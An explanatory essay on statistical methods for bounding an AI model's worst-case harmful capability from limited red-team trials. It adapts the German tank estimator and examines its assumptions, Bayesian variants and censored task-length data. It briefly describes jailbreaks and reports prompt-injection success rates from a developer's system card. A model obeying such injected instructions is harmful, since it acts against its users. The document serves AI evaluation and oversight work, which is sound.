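# Estimating an AI model's worst-case capability from a limited number of tests: the German tank method and what can replace it

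## What a set of tests can and cannot show about a model's worst case

An AI model's worst case is the most harmful output, or the highest level of skill at something dangerous, that anyone could get out of it. No one can measure this directly, so developers and outside evaluators run a limited number of tests and try to infer from the worst results how much worse the true worst case could be.

During the Second World War, Allied analysts used the serial numbers of captured tanks to estimate how many tanks Germany was building. They took the highest number they had seen and added a correction for the numbers that probably lay above it. Estimating a model's worst case is a similar problem, but the same method may not work when the worst output seen in testing takes the place of the highest serial number.

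### How a test becomes a number

The usual way to look for a model's worst behaviour is red-teaming. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a red team as a group of evaluators who search for vulnerabilities, limitations or potential for misuse. They start with a prompt or a task. This might be a plain request for instructions to make a toxic gas, the same request disguised to get round the model's training to refuse (a jailbreak), or a long job with software tools, such as breaking into a test server.

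The model then produces a response. It assigns probabilities to the possible next words, and software picks among them at random according to those probabilities, so the same prompt can produce nine refusals and then an answer.

A judge, which may be a person, a program or a second model, then gives the output a severity score, a number for how harmful or capable it is. The crudest score has two values, harmful and harmless; others run from 1 to 5 or from 0 to 100. One prompt, one output and one score make one trial. The evaluator runs k trials, and the highest score among them, m, is the sample maximum.

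Trials are easy to miscount. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) describes an expert who sends a hundred prompts and adapts each one to the last reply. That is one trial, because everything after the first prompt depends on what came before. Kaur also discusses the model card for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model. Testers used 328 prompts, sampled five responses to each, and found four prompts that drew a response worse than a fixed refusal. Four in 328 is a rate per prompt, but the rate that matters to users is the rate per response. Outsiders cannot calculate it, because the card does not give the number of bad responses among the 1,640.

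The choice of judge can change the measured rate of harmful output as much as the choice of model does. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave the same responses to eight judges taken from published red-teaming papers. On 520 responses from Meta's Llama-3 under one automated attack, the judges' rates of harmful output ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. A single human annotator put the rate at 5.0%. The rate also depended on the cutoff for harm. For one judge that scored responses from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 or higher as harmful gave a rate of 4.6%, while counting only 5s gave 1.3%.

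In these results, OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged 34 Llama-3 responses that the annotator did not count as harmful, and 32 of them contained standard refusal phrases. Mostly the model was declining to help with bombs or weapons, and the classifier reacted to the topic. One such mistake barely changes an average over 520 responses, but it can determine the maximum, m, because m is a single score.

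### Why people want an upper limit

A single successful trial shows that a model can do a task, such as writing a working cyberattack, even if it fails in later trials. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, call such results lower bounds on capability and argue that evaluations cannot establish an upper bound. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) takes the same view of developers' own tests.

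Release decisions still depend on the upper bound. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code through which developers can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. For the main risks, signatories commit to defining tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. Placing a model below a tier means asserting an upper limit on its capability. Signatories also commit to a safety margin, partly to allow for under-elicitation, which means that the testers' prompting, tools, sampling or further training drew out less than the model can do. The margin must be "appropriate for the systemic risk", but the chapter gives no number. A gap correction like the one for tanks would supply one, if anyone could justify it.

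Developers already make claims of this kind. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that its model Claude Sonnet 5 "does not cross" the company's capability threshold for automated AI research and development. It based this on Sonnet 5 being less capable than another of its models, Claude Mythos 5, on every automated evaluation. A year earlier, the company could not make a similar claim about Claude Opus 4 for biological and other mass-casualty weapons. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Anthropic released Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could not clearly rule out the dangerous level, even though it had not shown that the model was dangerous.

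OpenAI tested the worst case more directly before it released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download and retrain. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the model further, as an attacker might, to make it as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity. The retrained model still fell short of OpenAI's o3, which the company had already placed below its "High" risk level in both fields, and this contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. The experiment gives another lower bound, because a team with better data or more computing power might get further. But this bound is much more useful than one from a few hundred ordinary requests, because a harder attempt to raise the model's capability leaves less room for others to exceed the testers' best result.

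### Three questions under one name

People use "worst case" for at least three different things:

- How bad is the worst output that the model could ever produce?
- How bad will the worst of the next n outputs be?
- How often do outputs above some danger line occur?

Two models with the same worst possible output can differ greatly in how often they produce dangerous ones. Suppose responses are scored for severity from 0 to 100, and any score above 80 is dangerous. One in a thousand of the first model's responses scores above 80. The most harmful response it could ever write would score 97, but that response appears only once in ten billion. Over the next 10,000 responses, the model is almost certain to score above 80 at least once, while its chance of scoring 97 is about one in a million. The second model's worst possible response also scores 97, but only one in ten million of its responses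 scores above 80, so it produces dangerous outputs one ten-thousandth as often as the first.

The quantity to be estimated can also vary across rules and research papers. The EU code's capability tiers concern what a model can do at its peak, but another measure in the code commits signatories to estimating "the probability and severity of harm", which involves frequency as well.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) deals mainly with a model's next n outputs. It starts from the gap between evaluation sets, which hold hundreds or thousands of prompts, and models in use, which handle billions a day. The paper defines a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that one response to it shows the behaviour in question, and bases three measures on it. Aggregate risk is the chance that at least one of n responses shows the behaviour. Frequency is the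 share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen level. "Worst-query risk" is the largest elicitation probability among n prompts. "Worst" here means most likely to produce the behaviour, so the worst query could still produce something only mildly harmful.

The tank method estimates only the worst possible output, but a company about to open a model to the public may care more about how bad the model's next billion outputs will be.

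### Samples, populations and confidence

The population is everything we want to draw a conclusion about, and the sample is the part we have looked at. For tanks, the population is clearly all the tanks built. For a model, it is every response the model might give to every prompt people might send, and someone has to decide which prompts count.

That decision changes both the answer and its uncertainty. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from its accuracy across the wider set of similar questions. Estimates of accuracy across the wider set have larger margins of error, because the benchmark contains only a selection of those questions. Claims about a worst case nearly always concern the wider set.

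A distribution describes how often each score occurs in the population. Most severity scores would probably be low, with a thin tail of high scores, which is the part that matters for the worst case. Scores can vary between prompts and between responses to the same prompt. NIST gives an example from ordinary benchmarks in which a group of models averaged roughly 83% on each of two reasoning tasks, but their answers to a given question were fairly consistent on one task and varied more on the other.

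In red-teaming, evaluators need more prompts if a few rare prompts reliably produce harm, but more responses to each prompt if many prompts produce it once in a thousand tries.

Trials are independent when the outcome of one does not change the chances for another. Ten rewordings of the same request are not independent in this sense, since a model that refuses one will probably refuse the rest. Kaur applies a standard correction from survey statistics. If prompts come in families of c members, and ρ measures how closely results within a family agree (0 for not at all, 1 for perfectly), then k trials carry about as much information as

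k / (1 + (c − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With families of 25 and a ρ of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, and 520 prompts are worth about 153. This is an approximation, and Kaur recommends modelling the dependence directly where it is large.

The last term is the confidence level. Suppose an evaluator runs 520 independent trials and sees no harmful output. The true rate of harm could still be above zero, and Kaur gives an upper limit of 0.57% at 95% confidence. If the true rate were higher than that, fewer than one in twenty evaluations of this size would find no harmful output. The 95% describes how often the method gives a limit that holds, over many evaluations, not the probability that this particular model's rate is below the limit. The limit also applies only to how often harm occurs, not to how severe it is.

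### At least one event in n attempts

Rare outputs matter because people make so many attempts. Let p be the chance that a single attempt produces a harmful output. The chance that it does not is 1 − p. If attempts are independent, the chance that n of them all pass without harm is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, so the chance of at least one harmful output is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is one in a million and n is a million, the formula gives a 63% chance of at least one harmful output. The chance is below 100% because some runs of a million attempts contain two or three harmful outputs and others contain none.

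A million attempts is not many for a widely used model. Users were sending ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. If one message in a thousand were an attempt of the relevant kind, users would make a million attempts in less than ten hours. A red team that ran 520 trials on the same model would have had about a 0.05% chance of seeing even one harmful output, so its clean result would be correct but nearly useless for predicting whether the model would produce harmful outputs in deployment.

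When prompts differ in their elicitation probabilities, Jones and colleagues replace the repeated factor with one factor for each prompt:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The choice between the two formulas matters in practice. VentureBeat reported figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 on prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. In one setting, where the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6%. Starting from 17.8%, the simple formula gives a chance above 99% after only 24 attempts.

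The likely reason is that some attacks were harder to resist than others, so some succeeded at once while others failed repeatedly. If a fifth of them could never succeed, no number of repeats would take the total past 80%. The same kind of attack failed on all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment, so tests run only there would have sampled the wrong population for estimating the risk elsewhere.

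These formulas count events above a threshold set in advance, while the tank method estimates how severe the worst event is. The method suited tanks because their serial numbers ran in sequence up to a definite last one, and the analysts could treat each tank as equally likely to be captured. Severity scores may have no natural maximum apart from the top of the judge's scale, most of them probably sit near the bottom, and red teams search for bad outputs instead of sampling at random. No published work seems to apply the tank formula itself to an AI model. Whether it can be applied depends on how much of the formula still holds when those conditions are only partly met.

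## The German tank estimator and its gap correction

Early in 1943 the Economic Warfare Division, an intelligence unit at the American embassy in London, began studying the markings on captured German equipment. German manufacturers put serial numbers on tyres, tanks, guns and trucks to trace faulty parts and manage spares. *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II* (Ruggles and Brodie, 1947) describes how the division turned these numbers into production estimates, and how the estimates compared with German records after the war.

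The existing methods had worked badly. Analysts extrapolated from prewar figures, or relied on prisoners and secret sources who contradicted one another so often that their reports could support almost any number. The division started instead with about 2,000 tyre markings, then gathered about 1,200 tank chassis serial numbers. Most of the serial numbers came from captured documents, such as log books and repair records, and only some from the tanks themselves. At the time the Allies believed that Germany had built about 40,000 tanks. The division estimated from the chassis numbers that it had built no more than 14,000.

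For three months, Ruggles and Brodie set the serial-number estimate of monthly tank production beside the joint British and American intelligence estimate and the German armaments ministry's own figure:

| Month | German records | Serial-number estimate | Intelligence estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1940 | 122 | 169 | 1,000 |
| June 1941 | 271 | 244 | 1,550 |
| August 1942 | 342 | 327 | 1,550 |

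The serial-number estimate was 39% too high for June 1940, 10% too low for June 1941 and 4% too low for August 1942. The intelligence estimates were roughly four and a half to eight times the true figures.

Unlike the serial numbers in the textbook problem, the real chassis numbers had gaps. Two models of tank never shared the same block of 100 numbers, so a factory that changed its design left the rest of a block unused. The analysts noticed the gaps from the last two digits. Among the Mark II tanks in their sample, 42% of the numbers fell in the lowest quarter of a block and only 10% in the highest. They estimated how full the blocks were and reduced their totals to match. Gearbox numbers were easier to use, because each type of tank had only one or two unbroken series, and a few gearboxes were enough for a good estimate.

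The closest case to the textbook one involved the tyres of the Panther tank. Shortly before D-Day, the British had only two Panthers to examine. Each tyre carried its mould's number, and manufacturers numbered their moulds from 1. On one of the tanks, about 20 tyres came from the same manufacturer, and the highest mould number among them was 77. The average gap in the series was about 3, so the analysts estimated that the manufacturer had about 80 moulds. They made similar estimates for two other manufacturers and asked British firms how many wheels a mould could produce. From this they estimated that Germany produced 270 Panthers in February 1944, compared with 276 in German records.

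Going from 77 to 80 by adding the average gap is the German tank method.

### Deriving the formula

*The German Tank Problem & Navigating by Scent* (2026) credits the statistician Leo Goodman with formally presenting the method to the public in a 1952 paper. Suppose Germany has built N tanks numbered from 1 to N, and the Allies capture k of them, with every set of k tanks equally likely to be captured. The analyst wants to know N, and the highest number among the captured tanks is m, the sample maximum.

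Write C(N, k) for the number of ways to choose k things from N. There are C(N, k) possible sets of captured tanks. For the highest number to be m, the Allies must capture tank m and take the other k − 1 tanks from the m − 1 numbers below it, which can happen in C(m − 1, k − 1) ways. The chance that the sample maximum is m is therefore

C(m − 1, k − 1) / C(N, k)

With five tanks and two captures, for example, there are ten possible pairs. The highest number is 4 in three of them (1 and 4, 2 and 4, 3 and 4), so the chance that the highest number is 4 is 3 in 10.

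The next step is to find the average value of the sample maximum over all possible samples. This means multiplying each possible m by its chance and adding up the results. Clark, Gonye and Miller (2021), in *Lessons from the German Tank Problem*, simplify the sum with two facts about counting:

- m × C(m − 1, k − 1) equals k × C(m, k). Both count the ways to choose a committee of k people from m and put one of them in charge.
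- C(k, k) + C(k + 1, k) + … + C(N, k) equals C(N + 1, k + 1). Every set of k + 1 numbers between 1 and N + 1 has a highest member, and if that member is m + 1, the other k numbers come from the m below it.

The average is then k × C(N + 1, k + 1) / C(N, k), which reduces to

k(N + 1) / (k + 1)

With five tanks and two captures, the expected sample maximum is 2 × 6 / 3 = 4, one less than the true total.

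Solving for N gives N = (average maximum) × (1 + 1/k) − 1. The analyst has only one sample and does not know the average maximum, so the observed m has to stand in for it:

estimate of N = m + m/k − 1

The amount m/k − 1 is the gap correction. Although the estimator uses one observed maximum in place of the average maximum, it is unbiased, meaning that its estimates average out to the true total over many samples. For example, with five tanks and two captures, the maximum can be 2, 3, 4 or 5, with chances of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in 10. The corresponding estimates are 2, 3.5, 5 and 6.5, and their average, weighted by these chances, is exactly 5.

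### Why the correction is an average gap

Suppose the Allies capture four tanks, numbered 19, 40, 42 and 60. They missed 18 numbers below 19, 20 between 19 and 40, one between 40 and 42, and 17 between 42 and 60. That makes 56 missing numbers in four gaps, an average of 14 per gap. If the gap above 60 is about as long as the average, the last tank is around number 74. The formula gives the same estimate, since 60 + 60/4 − 1 = 74.

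The gap above the maximum should resemble the others because, under random sampling, all the gaps are the same length on average. The k captured numbers divide the N − k missing ones into k + 1 gaps, including one at each end, and the analyst can see all of them except the last.

Clark and colleagues also check the formula at its extremes. With one captured tank, the estimate is 2m − 1, which fits the fact that a single random serial number falls, on average, in the middle of the range. If the Allies have captured every tank, then m = k = N and the correction is zero.

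### Why the other numbers do not help

The formula uses only the highest number and how many numbers were sampled. If the numbers are a random sample, the others contain no further information about N. For example, if the highest of four numbers is 60, the other three are equally likely to be any three of the 59 numbers below it, whether Germany has built 61 tanks or 6,000. O'Neill (2022), in *The Distribution of Order Statistics Under Sampling Without Replacement*, proves this in general and uses it to show that no other unbiased estimator has a smaller variance (average squared error).

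*Serial number analysis* (Caminati, 2023), a set of slides based on Goodman's paper, shows that only one unbiased estimator can depend on the maximum alone. If there are exactly k tanks, the maximum must be k, so the estimate for a maximum of k has to be k. If there are k + 1 tanks, the maximum is either k or k + 1. Since the estimate for k is already fixed, only one estimate for k + 1 makes the average equal k + 1. The same reasoning fixes the estimate for each higher maximum in turn.

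An unbiased estimator that also uses the lower numbers cannot do better than Goodman's formula. Averaging such an estimator over all the values the lower numbers might have had, given the maximum, removes noise and keeps it unbiased. The result depends only on the maximum, so it must be Goodman's formula.

Lee and Miller (2022), in *Generalizing the German Tank Problem*, tested an estimator based on the second-highest number. Its variance is about twice that of the estimator based on the highest number in large samples, and about 2.7 times with four tanks. They also found that the best weighted average of the two puts all its weight on the highest number. Another alternative, which Cheng, Eck and Crawford (2019) also describe in *Estimating the size of a hidden finite set*, uses only the gaps between captured numbers and ignores the one below the lowest. For the four tanks, it gives 72.7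 instead of 74, and its variance is about 7% larger.

### How far off the estimate usually is

The variance of Goodman's estimator is

(N − k)(N + 1) / (k(k + 2))

Its square root, the standard deviation, measures the typical size of the error. If N is 74 and k is 4, the variance is about 219 and the standard deviation about 15. The typical error is therefore as large as the gap correction. Lee and Miller checked the formula with a million simulated samples of 10 tanks from 100. The estimates averaged 100.02 with a variance of 75.5, compared with the predicted 75.75.

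When the sample is a small part of the population, the estimate's standard deviation is roughly N/k, where N is the total number of tanks and k is the number captured. Doubling the number captured therefore halves the typical error, whereas halving the error of an ordinary average takes four times as many observations. This makes the method look attractive for expensive tests, but such a fast reduction in error depends on high serial numbers being as common as low ones.

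### Scores instead of serial numbers

Tank numbers are whole numbers, but a severity score might take any value. Suppose scores are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a true maximum θ. The chance that one score is no higher than x is x/θ, and the chance that k independent scores are all no higher than x is

(x/θ)ᵏ

Lee and Miller use this to show that the average sample maximum is kθ/(k + 1). The estimate of θ is therefore

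m(1 + 1/k)

This is the tank formula without the −1, because the scale is continuous and starts at 0. Four scores with a maximum of 60 give an estimate of 75. The gap correction, m/k, is a quarter of the sample maximum after four trials and a hundredth of it after 100.

### The Bayesian version

A Bayesian analysis gives a probability for every possible total, whereas Goodman's formula gives only a single number. These probabilities can be used to work out, for example, how likely it is that there are more than 100 tanks. *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* (2025) traces the approach to Harold Jeffreys, who used it on the same problem with tramcars before Goodman's paper.

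The analyst starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible N before seeing the sample. To get the posterior, the probabilities after seeing the sample, the analyst multiplies each prior probability by the chance of drawing that sample and rescales the results to add up to 1. If there are N tanks, the chance of capturing a particular set of four is 1/C(N, 4). With a flat prior, which makes all totals equally likely, the posterior probability of N is therefore proportional to 1/C(N, 4) for N of 60 or more and zero below that.

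For the sample 19, 40, 42 and 60, almost exactly half of this probability lies at 74 or below and half at 75 or above, so the median is about 74.5. The mean is much higher, at 88.5. It comes from a formula that Höhle and Held (2006), in *Bayesian Estimation of the Size of a Population*, and several others have derived for the flat prior:

(m − 1)(k − 1) / (k − 2)

The most probable total is 60, since each larger total makes the observed sample less likely. The mean is higher because the total cannot be below 60 but could be far above it.

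The choice of prior affects all these figures. Simon (2023), in *A Bayesian treatment of the German tank problem*, works through a sample of three tanks numbered 3, 14 and 15. With a flat prior that stops at 35 tanks, the posterior median is 19 and the smallest set of totals holding at least 80% of the probability runs from 15 to 25. Raising the prior's upper limit to 70 moves the median only to 20 but extends the 80% set to 29. The upper end of the estimate, which matters most for a worst case, is more sensitive to the prior than the median is.

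The shape of the prior matters as well as its limit. For continuous scores, *An exposition of the false confidence theorem* (2018) uses a prior proportional to 1/θ, which gives less weight to large maxima. The posterior chance that θ exceeds x is then (m/x)ᵏ. A flat prior gives (m/x)ᵏ⁻¹, which is what the 1/θ prior would give with the same maximum and one fewer trial. For four scores with a maximum of 60, the 1/θ prior gives a median of 71 and a mean of 80, while the flat prior gives 76 and 90. With 100 scores the difference would be negligible.

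With a single tank, the flat prior doesn't give a valid posterior. If the captured tank is number 60, the posterior probability of each total N from 60 upwards would be proportional to 1/N. The sum 1/60 + 1/61 + 1/62 + … grows without limit, so no rescaling can make the probabilities add up to 1. Assuming a largest possible total fixes this, but the answer then depends heavily on that limit. A limit of 1,000 tanks gives a median of about 244, and a limit of a million gives about 7,700. Two tanks are enough for a proper posterior, but its mean is finite only with three or more.

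### From an estimate to an upper limit

A worst-case claim needs a number that the true maximum is unlikely to exceed. For continuous scores this follows from the chance that all k scores fall below a given point. Take a fraction f of the true maximum. The chance that every score is below fθ is fᵏ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives f = 0.05^(1/k), so in 95% of samples the sample maximum is at least 0.05^(1/k) times θ. Turned around, the statement becomes an upper limit that holds in 95% of samples:

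θ ≤ m × 20^(1/k)

For four scores with a maximum of 60, the 95% limit is 127. The exact calculation for four tanks, which have whole numbers and cannot be captured twice, gives 125. Both limits are far above the estimate of 74 or 75. A Bayesian calculation with the 1/θ prior also gives 127 for the scores, because (m/x)ᵏ equals 0.05 at that point. With the flat prior, the 95% limit is 163.

The point estimate m(1 + 1/k) is not an upper limit at all. It falls below θ whenever the sample maximum is less than kθ/(k + 1), and the chance of that is

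(k/(k + 1))ᵏ

With four trials this is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. More trials hardly help: the chance never drops below about 37%.

| Trials (k) | Point estimate | 95% upper limit | Chance that the point estimate is too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2m | 20m | 50% |
| 2 | 1.5m | 4.47m | 44% |
| 4 | 1.25m | 2.11m | 41% |
| 10 | 1.1m | 1.35m | 39% |
| 20 | 1.05m | 1.16m | 38% |
| 100 | 1.01m | 1.03m | 37% |

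An unbiased estimator can be too low this often because its errors balance only on average. The sample maximum cannot exceed θ, so the estimate is never more than θ/k too high, but an unlucky sample can leave it much further below θ. If a developer used the ordinary gap correction as a safety margin, the margin would be too small in more than a third of cases. The shortfall would usually be slight after many trials, but it would still matter if the estimate were just below a danger line. For larger samples, the 95% limit adds about 3m/k to the sample maximum, three times the ordinary correction.

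With enough trials, the limit falls suspiciously close to the highest observed score. If 520 trials produce a highest severity score of 80 out of 100, the formula puts the 95% limit for the true maximum at 80.5. The formula assumes that all scores up to the maximum are equally common, so if the maximum were 100, about 104 of the 520 trials would have scored above 80. The limit follows from that assumption, but few people would accept the assumption for harmful outputs, which may become much rarer as they become more severe.

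### What the formula assumes

The tank formula requires a known scale, equally likely values, fair sampling, a fixed and finite population, and numbers read without error. The wartime analysts and Goodman had trouble with several of these conditions.

The scale is known if the analyst knows where the numbering starts and how it proceeds. When the starting number is unknown, Clark and colleagues estimate the total as s(1 + 2/(k − 1)) − 1, where s is the spread between the lowest and highest observed numbers. Goodman had applied essentially this formula in 1954 to 31 pieces of university furniture, with serial numbers from 83 to 2,787. It gives a total of about 2,883, and the university's records showed 2,885. The estimate was lucky to be this close, although people often quote the example as proof of the method's accuracy. The variance formula that Cheng and colleagues give for this case implies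 a standard deviation of about 129.

Each serial number occurs once, so high numbers are as common as low ones unless the manufacturer leaves blocks half empty. Goodman tested his furniture numbers for evenness by comparing their running count with the straight line that an even spread would produce, and they passed. But Stratigery's *Practical Techniques in Serial Number Analysis* describes a simulation in which the same test often failed to detect an uneven spread. The simulated samples of 31 numbers came from a bell-shaped distribution centred on 500, instead of an even spread up to 2,885. The average estimate was about 1,530, just over half of what it should have been, yet 67 of the 100 samples passed the test.

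Fair sampling means that every set of k members has the same chance of being the sample. O'Neill calls this assumption "tenuous" for captured tanks, and takes the estimator's success as a sign that it still works under modest departures from fair sampling. Large departures, however, led to large errors. Allied field teams neglected assault guns, and one collector was known for being "Panther-happy". The analysts had no serial numbers for many types of assault gun, and they underestimated production by 71% in 1942 and 62% in 1943.

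The population must also stay fixed while the analyst samples it, and it must be the one the analyst wants to count. German factories kept building tanks, so each estimate applied only to a particular date. For the V-1 flying bomb, the division had to rely on component serial numbers, and it estimated that Germany had made 18,000 bombs in June and July 1944. The true figure was probably no more than 6,000. The component numbers were accurate, but a shortage of sheet metal had held up final assembly. The first report on the V-2 rocket gave a minimum estimate of 670, when the actual number was 1,900. Many of the uncounted rockets were experimental ones that Germany had numbered in a separate series and never fired at England or Belgium.

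Finally, the numbers have to be read correctly, and the highest matters far more than the rest. In the sample of four tanks, miscopying 40 as 46 leaves the estimate at 74, but miscopying 60 as 80 raises it to 99. A judge that mistakes a refusal for harm can inflate an estimate in the same way, and further trials cannot correct the error because the false maximum stays in the sample.

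## Choosing a quantity that has a maximum worth estimating

Tank serial numbers were unusually well suited to estimating a maximum. There was a highest number, the Allies did not know it, and they could have captured the tank that carried it like any other. Most quantities that people measure in AI models lack at least one of these features. Some have a maximum that is known in advance, and others go higher than any available test can measure.

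The recent robotics paper *The German Tank Problem & Navigating by Scent* applies the tank formula to a quantity that does have a real maximum, the concentration of a smell, which is highest at the source because a smell only weakens as air carries it away. The paper describes a drone that follows a smell and needs a rule for when to stop. Each sensor reading takes the place of a serial number, and the concentration at the source takes the place of the highest serial number. The drone's software calculates a 97.5% upper limit for the concentration at the source from the highest reading, m, and the number of readings, k. The drone may land only if 1.25 times its current reading reaches that limit. After 20 readings the limit is about 1.2m, so the drone may land if its latest reading is its highest. Before the 17th reading the limit is more than 1.25m, so the drone can't land anywhere.

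In the test flights, the drone always landed within a metre of the source. Every flight used the formula, so we can't tell from the results how much it helped. The readings also violated the formula's main assumption, because they tend to be weak far from the source and cluster near the maximum close to it. But the maximum existed, and a drone can tolerate an error of 10% or 20% in the estimate of it.

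The drone's sensor can also reach the top of its range before the drone reaches the source. The readings then stop rising, and the rule permits a landing. According to the paper, this is mostly harmless because a sensor at its limit is probably close to the source. But a top score on a test does not indicate that an AI model is close to the limit of its capability.

### Scores with a known top

Many judges score responses from 0 to 1. The person who wrote the judge's instructions chose that maximum, so there is no need to estimate it. The tank formula doesn't include this limit, so it can give impossible estimates. If the highest of 20 scores is 0.98, the formula estimates a true maximum of 1.029.

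The highest score that a particular language model can reach is usually also 1, the top of the scale. The model gives every possible next word a number, and the software turns these numbers into probabilities by taking their exponentials and dividing each by the total. An exponential is never zero, so every word has some chance of coming next, and every string of words has some chance of appearing, including the most harmful text the judge could score.

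The chance may be extremely small. Suppose a set of dangerous instructions is 500 words long, and the model gives each successive word a probability of one in a thousand. The chance of the whole text is then one in 10¹⁵⁰⁰. A weak model from 2019 also has a nonzero chance of writing the same instructions, and so does random typing. A maximum that is the same for all three doesn't help decide which model to release.

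Many developers truncate the sampling by discarding the least likely words at each step. This makes some strings impossible, so the maximum can fall below the top of the scale. But the maximum then depends on the sampling settings as well as the model, and anyone who can change the settings or download the weights can remove the limit.

Nobody knows the probability of the worst outputs. An evaluator could set a minimum frequency, say one response in a billion, and estimate the highest severity that the model reaches at least that often. That severity would differ between a weak model and a strong one. But rarer responses can score higher, so it is not a maximum, and the tank formula does not estimate it.

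### Tasks that run out

Task length looks more promising, because someone can always think of a longer task. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gives models software tasks and times skilled people on the same tasks. METR then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the time a person needs, as its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

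A time horizon is not a maximum, and a model may not have a sharp maximum. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. But to locate either a horizon or a maximum, evaluators need tasks that the model fails.

In 2026 METR began to run out of sufficiently hard tasks. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228, and the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The suite still had few tasks that the newest models could not do, and none longer than 30 hours. A few weeks later METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the uncertainty interval ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model had solved some of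 the hardest tasks. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, to its results and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite.

METR then built harder tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on these tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continues, the longest horizon will reach about 270 hours within a year, and METR would need tasks that take nearly seven working weeks just to find the point where the best models fail half the time.

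Statisticians call an observation censored when they know only that it lies beyond some limit. If a bathroom scale stops at 150 kg, a reading of 150 means the person weighs at least 150 kg. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* makes the same point about test scores, noting that a really good model and an extremely good one both get 100%.

The tank formula goes badly wrong on censored data. If Germany had kept every tank numbered above 10,000 away from the front, the captured numbers would spread evenly up to 10,000 and would tend to pass any test for evenness. The estimate would be about 10,000 whether Germany had built 11,000 tanks or 50,000. Similarly, if a model passed all 228 tasks in a suite and the longest took 30 hours, the formula would put the model's maximum at 30.1 hours, which reflects the length of the suite's longest task rather than the limit of the model's ability.

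The correct treatment is to record the result as "at least 30 hours", but the upper end then depends on the curve the analyst assumes. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) shows how much this can matter. METR took Opus 4.6's results and changed every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes into a success. This lowered the estimated horizon from 12 hours to 9, even though the results had improved. METR's usual curve allows for almost no failures on very easy tasks, so fitting even a few requires a gentler slope, which means the curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. With no tasks above 30 hours, there is little data to constrain the curve at that end.

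The choice of tasks had an even larger effect. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the difference came from a handful of machine-learning tasks that the model did very well on. METR found no sign that the model had memorised them, and suspected that the drop mainly reflected how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

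### Danger levels in order

Evaluators can also order their tests by danger, so that passing a higher test indicates a more dangerous model. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models this kind of testing mathematically and is probably the closest work in the AI literature to the tank problem.

In their model, danger is measured on a single scale, and the AI system being tested has a true level θ. Only tests at or below θ can detect the danger, and they may miss it. The estimate m is the highest level at which a test detects danger, and it can never exceed θ because the model allows no false alarms.

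How far m falls short of θ depends on the test sensitivity, r(y). This is the rate of detection at level y, ignoring whatever happens on the tests above it. In a thin slice of the scale of width dy, the chance of a detection is r(y) × dy. For m to be no higher than some level y, the tests in every slice between y and θ have to miss. Multiplying together the chances of all these misses gives

P(m ≤ y) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y to θ

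Bova and colleagues derive the same formula from a differential equation. If F(y) is the chance that m is at most y, then the probability density of m at y is r(y) × F(y), because m is y only if the tests detect something at y and nothing above it. So r is the slope of the logarithm of F, and integrating r gives the formula. If y is the bottom of the scale, the formula gives the chance that the tests detect nothing.

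Suppose the sensitivity is a constant r and the scale starts at 0. The average shortfall is then

(1 − e^(−rθ)) / r

As θ grows, the average shortfall soon settles at 1/r. It is half a unit when the sensitivity r is 2 detections per unit of danger, and two units when r is 0.5. Bova and colleagues call the bias positive, but they define it as the average estimate minus the true level, which is negative here because the estimate is too low on average.

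They also calculate the detection lag, the time between an AI system crossing a danger line and the tests detecting it. They let the danger level rise by one unit per time step and assume that earlier test results carry over, so only the newly reachable tests add information. With constant sensitivity, the chance that the crossing is still undetected after s steps is e^(−rs).

Their examples put the danger line at 5 on a scale from 0 to 10, and some change the sensitivity at level 6. Sensitivities of 2, 0.5 and 0.1 reproduce the results they report, and the formula then gives these more exact values:

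| Sensitivity below 6 | Sensitivity above 6 | Chance of never noticing | Average lag when noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | under 0.01% | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 8% | 1.55 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 9% | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 41% | 1.27 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.03% | 1.40 |
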